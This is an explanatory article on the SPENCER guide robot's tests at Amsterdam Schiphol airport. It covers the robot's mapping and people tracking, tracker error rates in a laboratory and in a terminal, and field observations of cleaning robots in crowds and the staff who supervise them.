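*SPENCER* (Triebel, Arras and colleagues, 2015) describes the software as it stood shortly before the first airport test. To locate itself, the robot measured the distance to surrounding surfaces with laser scanners and compared the results with a map. The map divided the building into cells. For each cell, it stored the probability that the cell was occupied and a bell curve describing where in the cell the surfaces lay. The software looked for the position at which the new measurements best fitted the map, then used those measurements to update the map.

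On a recording made from a car, the estimated position was off by 1.7 metres after 1.5 kilometres. On ten hours of data from a large industrial site, the error stayed under 10 centimetres. Neither figure comes from an airport, where people and trolleys often hide the walls.

Achim Lilienthal led the mapping work at Örebro University in Sweden. In the university's *Robot to help passengers find their way at airport*, he explains that the hardest objects are "temporarily permanent", such as a luggage trolley parked for an unknown time. He thought moving people were easier to deal with. If the software treats the trolley as part of the building, it may misjudge the robot's position once the trolley has gone. The luggage detectors tested at airports had similar trouble with suitcases that stood still for too long.

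The lasers scanned a flat slice of the surroundings about 65 cm above the floor to find people. The software grouped neighbouring points into clusters, took 17 measurements of each cluster and used a classifier to decide whether it was a person. It also searched images from depth cameras, which record the distance to each point in the picture, for the shape of a head and shoulders up to five metres away. The software then predicted where each person would be next, assuming a constant speed and direction, and matched new detections to those predictions. People who stayed close together and moved the same way probably belonged to one group.

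The software gave every patch of floor a penalty and chose the path with the lowest total. Penalties were high near people and in the gaps between members of a group, so the chosen path usually went around a family even if the shortest one went through it. The researchers estimated some of the penalties from examples of good behaviour, using simulated crowds because testing the real robot in large crowds was too expensive. CNRS News' *Navigating the Crowd with SPENCER* (2016) adds that the robot adjusted its speed to its passengers and turned its head before a bend to signal the turn.

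Groups remained a weak point. If a passenger travelling alone stopped following, the robot was supposed to stop and wait. But it counted a group as following as long as one member did, so it would have carried on with a parent while a child wandered off. Triebel and colleagues wanted to identify a spokesperson whom the rest of the group would follow. They couldn't rely on voices in a noisy airport, and experiments with gestures were inconclusive, so for the time being they used clues such as height, which at least ruled out children.

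### Four people in a laboratory, 172 in a terminal

In *On Multi-Modal People Tracking from Mobile Platforms*, Linder, Breuers and colleagues ran the same tracking software on two four-minute recordings. In the first, the robot stood still in a narrow laboratory while four people moved erratically around it, hid one another from its view and stopped abruptly. The researchers meant this to imitate people who play with a robot or test its abilities.

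The second recording was made at Schiphol. A mobile platform with nearly the same sensors as the robot stood beside a stream of passengers leaving a plane, then joined them on their way into an open hall. It had 20 to 30 people around it almost all the time, and the researchers marked the paths of 172 people by hand.

The tracking score starts at 100% and loses points for false positives (tracks where there is no person), misses, and identity switches, in which the software confuses one person with another. Each is a percentage of the number of real people, counted over the whole recording. These are the results for a simple tracker and for the one the project had developed, both using lasers and depth cameras:

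| Tracker and place | Score | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, laboratory | 18.1% | 77.6% | 3.7% |
| Simple, terminal | 62.1% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Project's own, laboratory | 77.4% | 16.5% | 5.4% |
| Project's own, terminal | 64.2% | 3.3% | 32.4% |

The simple tracker appears to have performed much better in the terminal than in the laboratory largely because more people were present, and false positives are measured as a percentage of that number. Detecting one person who isn't there adds 25 percentage points of false positives when four people are present, but only four points when there are 25. The project's tracker produced about the same number of false detections in both places, a little under one at any moment.

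However, misses rose sharply. In the terminal, the project's tracker had no track for about 32% of people, not counting anyone completely hidden from the laser at the time. The tracker accepted a series of detections as a person only after they had moved at a plausible walking speed. This kept out chairs, which had caused many of the simple tracker's false positives, but it also delayed recognizing real people. The delay probably recurred often in crowds, where people keep disappearing behind one another and reappearing.

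Linder and colleagues point out that false detections of people can make a robot stop, while missed detections may lead it to cut across someone's path or even run into them.

A guide robot also has to distinguish its passenger from the other people around it. In the laboratory, the project's tracker made roughly 60 identity switches, or one every 16 seconds for each person. In the terminal, it made about one per passenger, and the average passenger was within range for only about 35 seconds. The distance between gates can exceed 800 metres, which takes more than 13 minutes at one metre per second. Someone walking directly behind the robot is easier to track than a passing stranger, but over that distance the software would probably still have confused the passenger with somebody else. Linder and colleagues concluded that the software needed to re-identify people by their appearance, which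 would be very difficult at an airport with 150,000 passengers a day.

The quality of the detections mattered more than the choice of tracker. In early experiments, the researchers introduced a distribution shift by using a laser detector trained on data from a different model of scanner. The training examples were also less carefully chosen. The detector produced more than two false positives for every real person, and the scores fell to between −130% and −330%.

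The whole-body detector, which searched ordinary camera images, also mistook reflections on floors and walls for people, and glass sometimes caused errors in the laser readings. Removing the detector raised the project's score in the terminal from 62.1% to 64.2%, but it also increased the misses.

In the laboratory, the team discarded any detection that coincided with a wall or furniture on the map. This raised the simple tracker's score from 15% to 78% with all the detectors switched on. The team couldn't try this at the airport because they had no map of it, and a map would not have shown newly parked trolleys.

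### Nine groups of passengers

The team first tested the robot at partner sites in Toulouse and Freiburg, then took it to Schiphol for a week from 30 November 2015. No passengers took part in this phase, according to Greek Travel Pages' *Robot ‘Spencer’ to Guide KLM Passengers at Amsterdam Airport Schiphol* (2015). International Airport Review's *Examining the use of robotics in airport customer service* (2016) reports that the robot was "overwhelmed" by changing light, glass, dense crowds, and gate areas and shops whose appearance could change several times a day.

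The researchers had until the end of March to improve it. Combining the partners' software was itself a problem, and Lilienthal said that a small error could take an unpredictably long time to find. Representatives of the European Commission, which was paying for most of the project, were due to attend the final demonstration.

In the successful demonstration, the robot scanned boarding passes and led passengers from gate B28 to gate C36. Kai Arras, the project's coordinator, calls the project "a tremendous success" in Örebro University's *Spencer* and says the robot acted safely and without disruption. International Airport Review does not explain which of December's problems the team had solved.

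*A guide robot at the airport* (2017) reports that the robot guided nine groups in the field trial. Even if all nine reached their gate without trouble, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 66% to 100%, so the true failure rate could still be as high as one in three. An operator with a remote emergency button was present throughout testing. Arras's safety claim therefore applies to the robot and its operator together. Judging the robot alone would require knowing how often the operator stepped in.

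The demonstration also didn't test whether the robot reduced missed connections, which was KLM's reason for wanting it. To find out, the airline would have had to compare guided passengers with similar passengers who followed the signs. Passengers may have managed well with the signs alone, since the airport was remodelled during the project and Lilienthal admitted that it was now much easier to find one's way around. A doctoral thesis from the University of Twente, *Investigating positioning and gaze behaviors of social robots*, concludes that a robot at an airport would mainly be useful for helping people who rarely fly, or for providing information when normal operations break down.

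### When every path looks blocked

A cautious planner can fail in a crowd even with perfect tracking. It predicts where everyone will walk and keeps the robot away from those places. When enough people are nearby, their predicted paths cover all the available floor, and the robot stops. Pedestrians get through the same crowd because each expects the others to give way a little, and adjusts when they do. A robot that waits for a clear path may stand in people's way until the crowd has gone.

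For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed this kind of problem with two commercial cleaning robots at a large European airport, where staff used them every day. The researchers recorded six hours of video and studied 40 incidents closely.

In one, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with a child. All four stopped too, since they couldn't tell whether it was letting them pass. After a few seconds they walked around it, just as it started moving again into the path of the mother and child. She had to pull the child along to get past in time. The robot avoided a collision, but it made people's next move harder because it reacted to where they had been.

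In another, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The customers stepped apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled from side to side. One woman made the gap wider. The robot then turned away and drove around the queue, and another customer had to move.

Where a robot worked could cause trouble even when it could detect everyone. One cleaning robot moved back and forth about a metre from some toilet doors, where travellers were waiting for companions. It drove between a couple and their luggage, so they had to grab their bags, and later it stopped in front of the door. A human cleaner would have quickly seen why people were standing there and cleaned somewhere else first.

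Conditions could also change within minutes. A robot was sweeping around a closed gate without bothering anyone when a plane arrived and its passengers began to come out. The robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley, in the way of the crowd, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it off by hand. Linder and colleagues had also noticed that the best settings for some trackers differ between an empty gate and one where a plane has just arrived.

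The travellers in these scenes were patient, and some were amused, but other people are less predictable. Brown and colleagues cite early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors, and a study from Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. Such help can make a trial look more successful than it was, because a rescued robot still completes its journey. The Twente thesis reports that people rearrange their group when a robot approaches, so the software has to recognise a formation that the robot has just changed.

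The researchers chose especially interesting scenes and did not set out to evaluate the cleaning robots, so these incidents don't show how often the robots caused trouble. The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the airport considered the robots a success. Brown and colleagues respond that small frustrations accumulate, and that such problems would be more disruptive in a terminal with many of these robots than in one with a few.

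### The staff behind the robots

The cleaning robots needed a lot of help. Brown and colleagues list 12 episodes, and the robot was driving itself in only four of them. In five, staff were moving it to or from its work or taking it up or down in a lift. Staff took over from a robot in two more, once for each model, and the last was a call to customer support. These are counts of episodes rather than minutes, and a robot may clean for a long time between interventions, but they show that these "autonomous" robots still needed people to help run them.

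The cleaners also swept under benches, where the robots couldn't go, and sometimes cleaned again where a robot had already been. They preferred to send the robots out at night, when the gates were quieter. According to the researchers, the robots saved the staff time but also created new work, because the staff had to supervise them and deal with the problems they caused.

Supervision matters even more for a guide robot. KLM's chief operating officer, René de Groot, hoped that robots would give staff more time for passengers with harder problems. In the SPENCER trial, each journey occupied at least one operator, who could have walked the passengers to the gate instead. A finished product might not need as much supervision as a research prototype. But the saving depends on one person supervising several robots at once, and the trial had only one robot.

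### Schiphol ten years later

After the final test, CNRS News expected SPENCER to go on sale eventually and appear in an airport, station or shopping centre, but International Airport Review thought much research remained before the robot could become a viable product.

Schiphol has since tried other machines. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) lists the airport's automation projects and the stage each has reached. Floor-cleaning robots have passed their tests with the main contractor, and the airport is now introducing more of them. This expansion is stronger evidence than a demonstration, since the airport bears the consequences if the robots work badly, but the list has no measurements of how well they clean or how much help they need.

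The published result from Turin airport is more limited. *Lambdas at the Far Edge* (2026) reports that in a final demonstration two robots searched a small area for debris and found "a few" pieces. It doesn't report how many they missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated. The robots also did not have to deal with passengers.

The Schiphol project closest to SPENCER is a self-driving wheelchair meant to take passengers with reduced mobility from security to their gate without human assistance. The airport has put it on hold after feasibility tests. The list gives no reason, but the wheelchair's task is harder than a cleaning robot's. Cleaners can keep a robot away from a gate until the crowd has gone, while a passenger in a wheelchair has a flight to catch and must travel when the terminal is busy.
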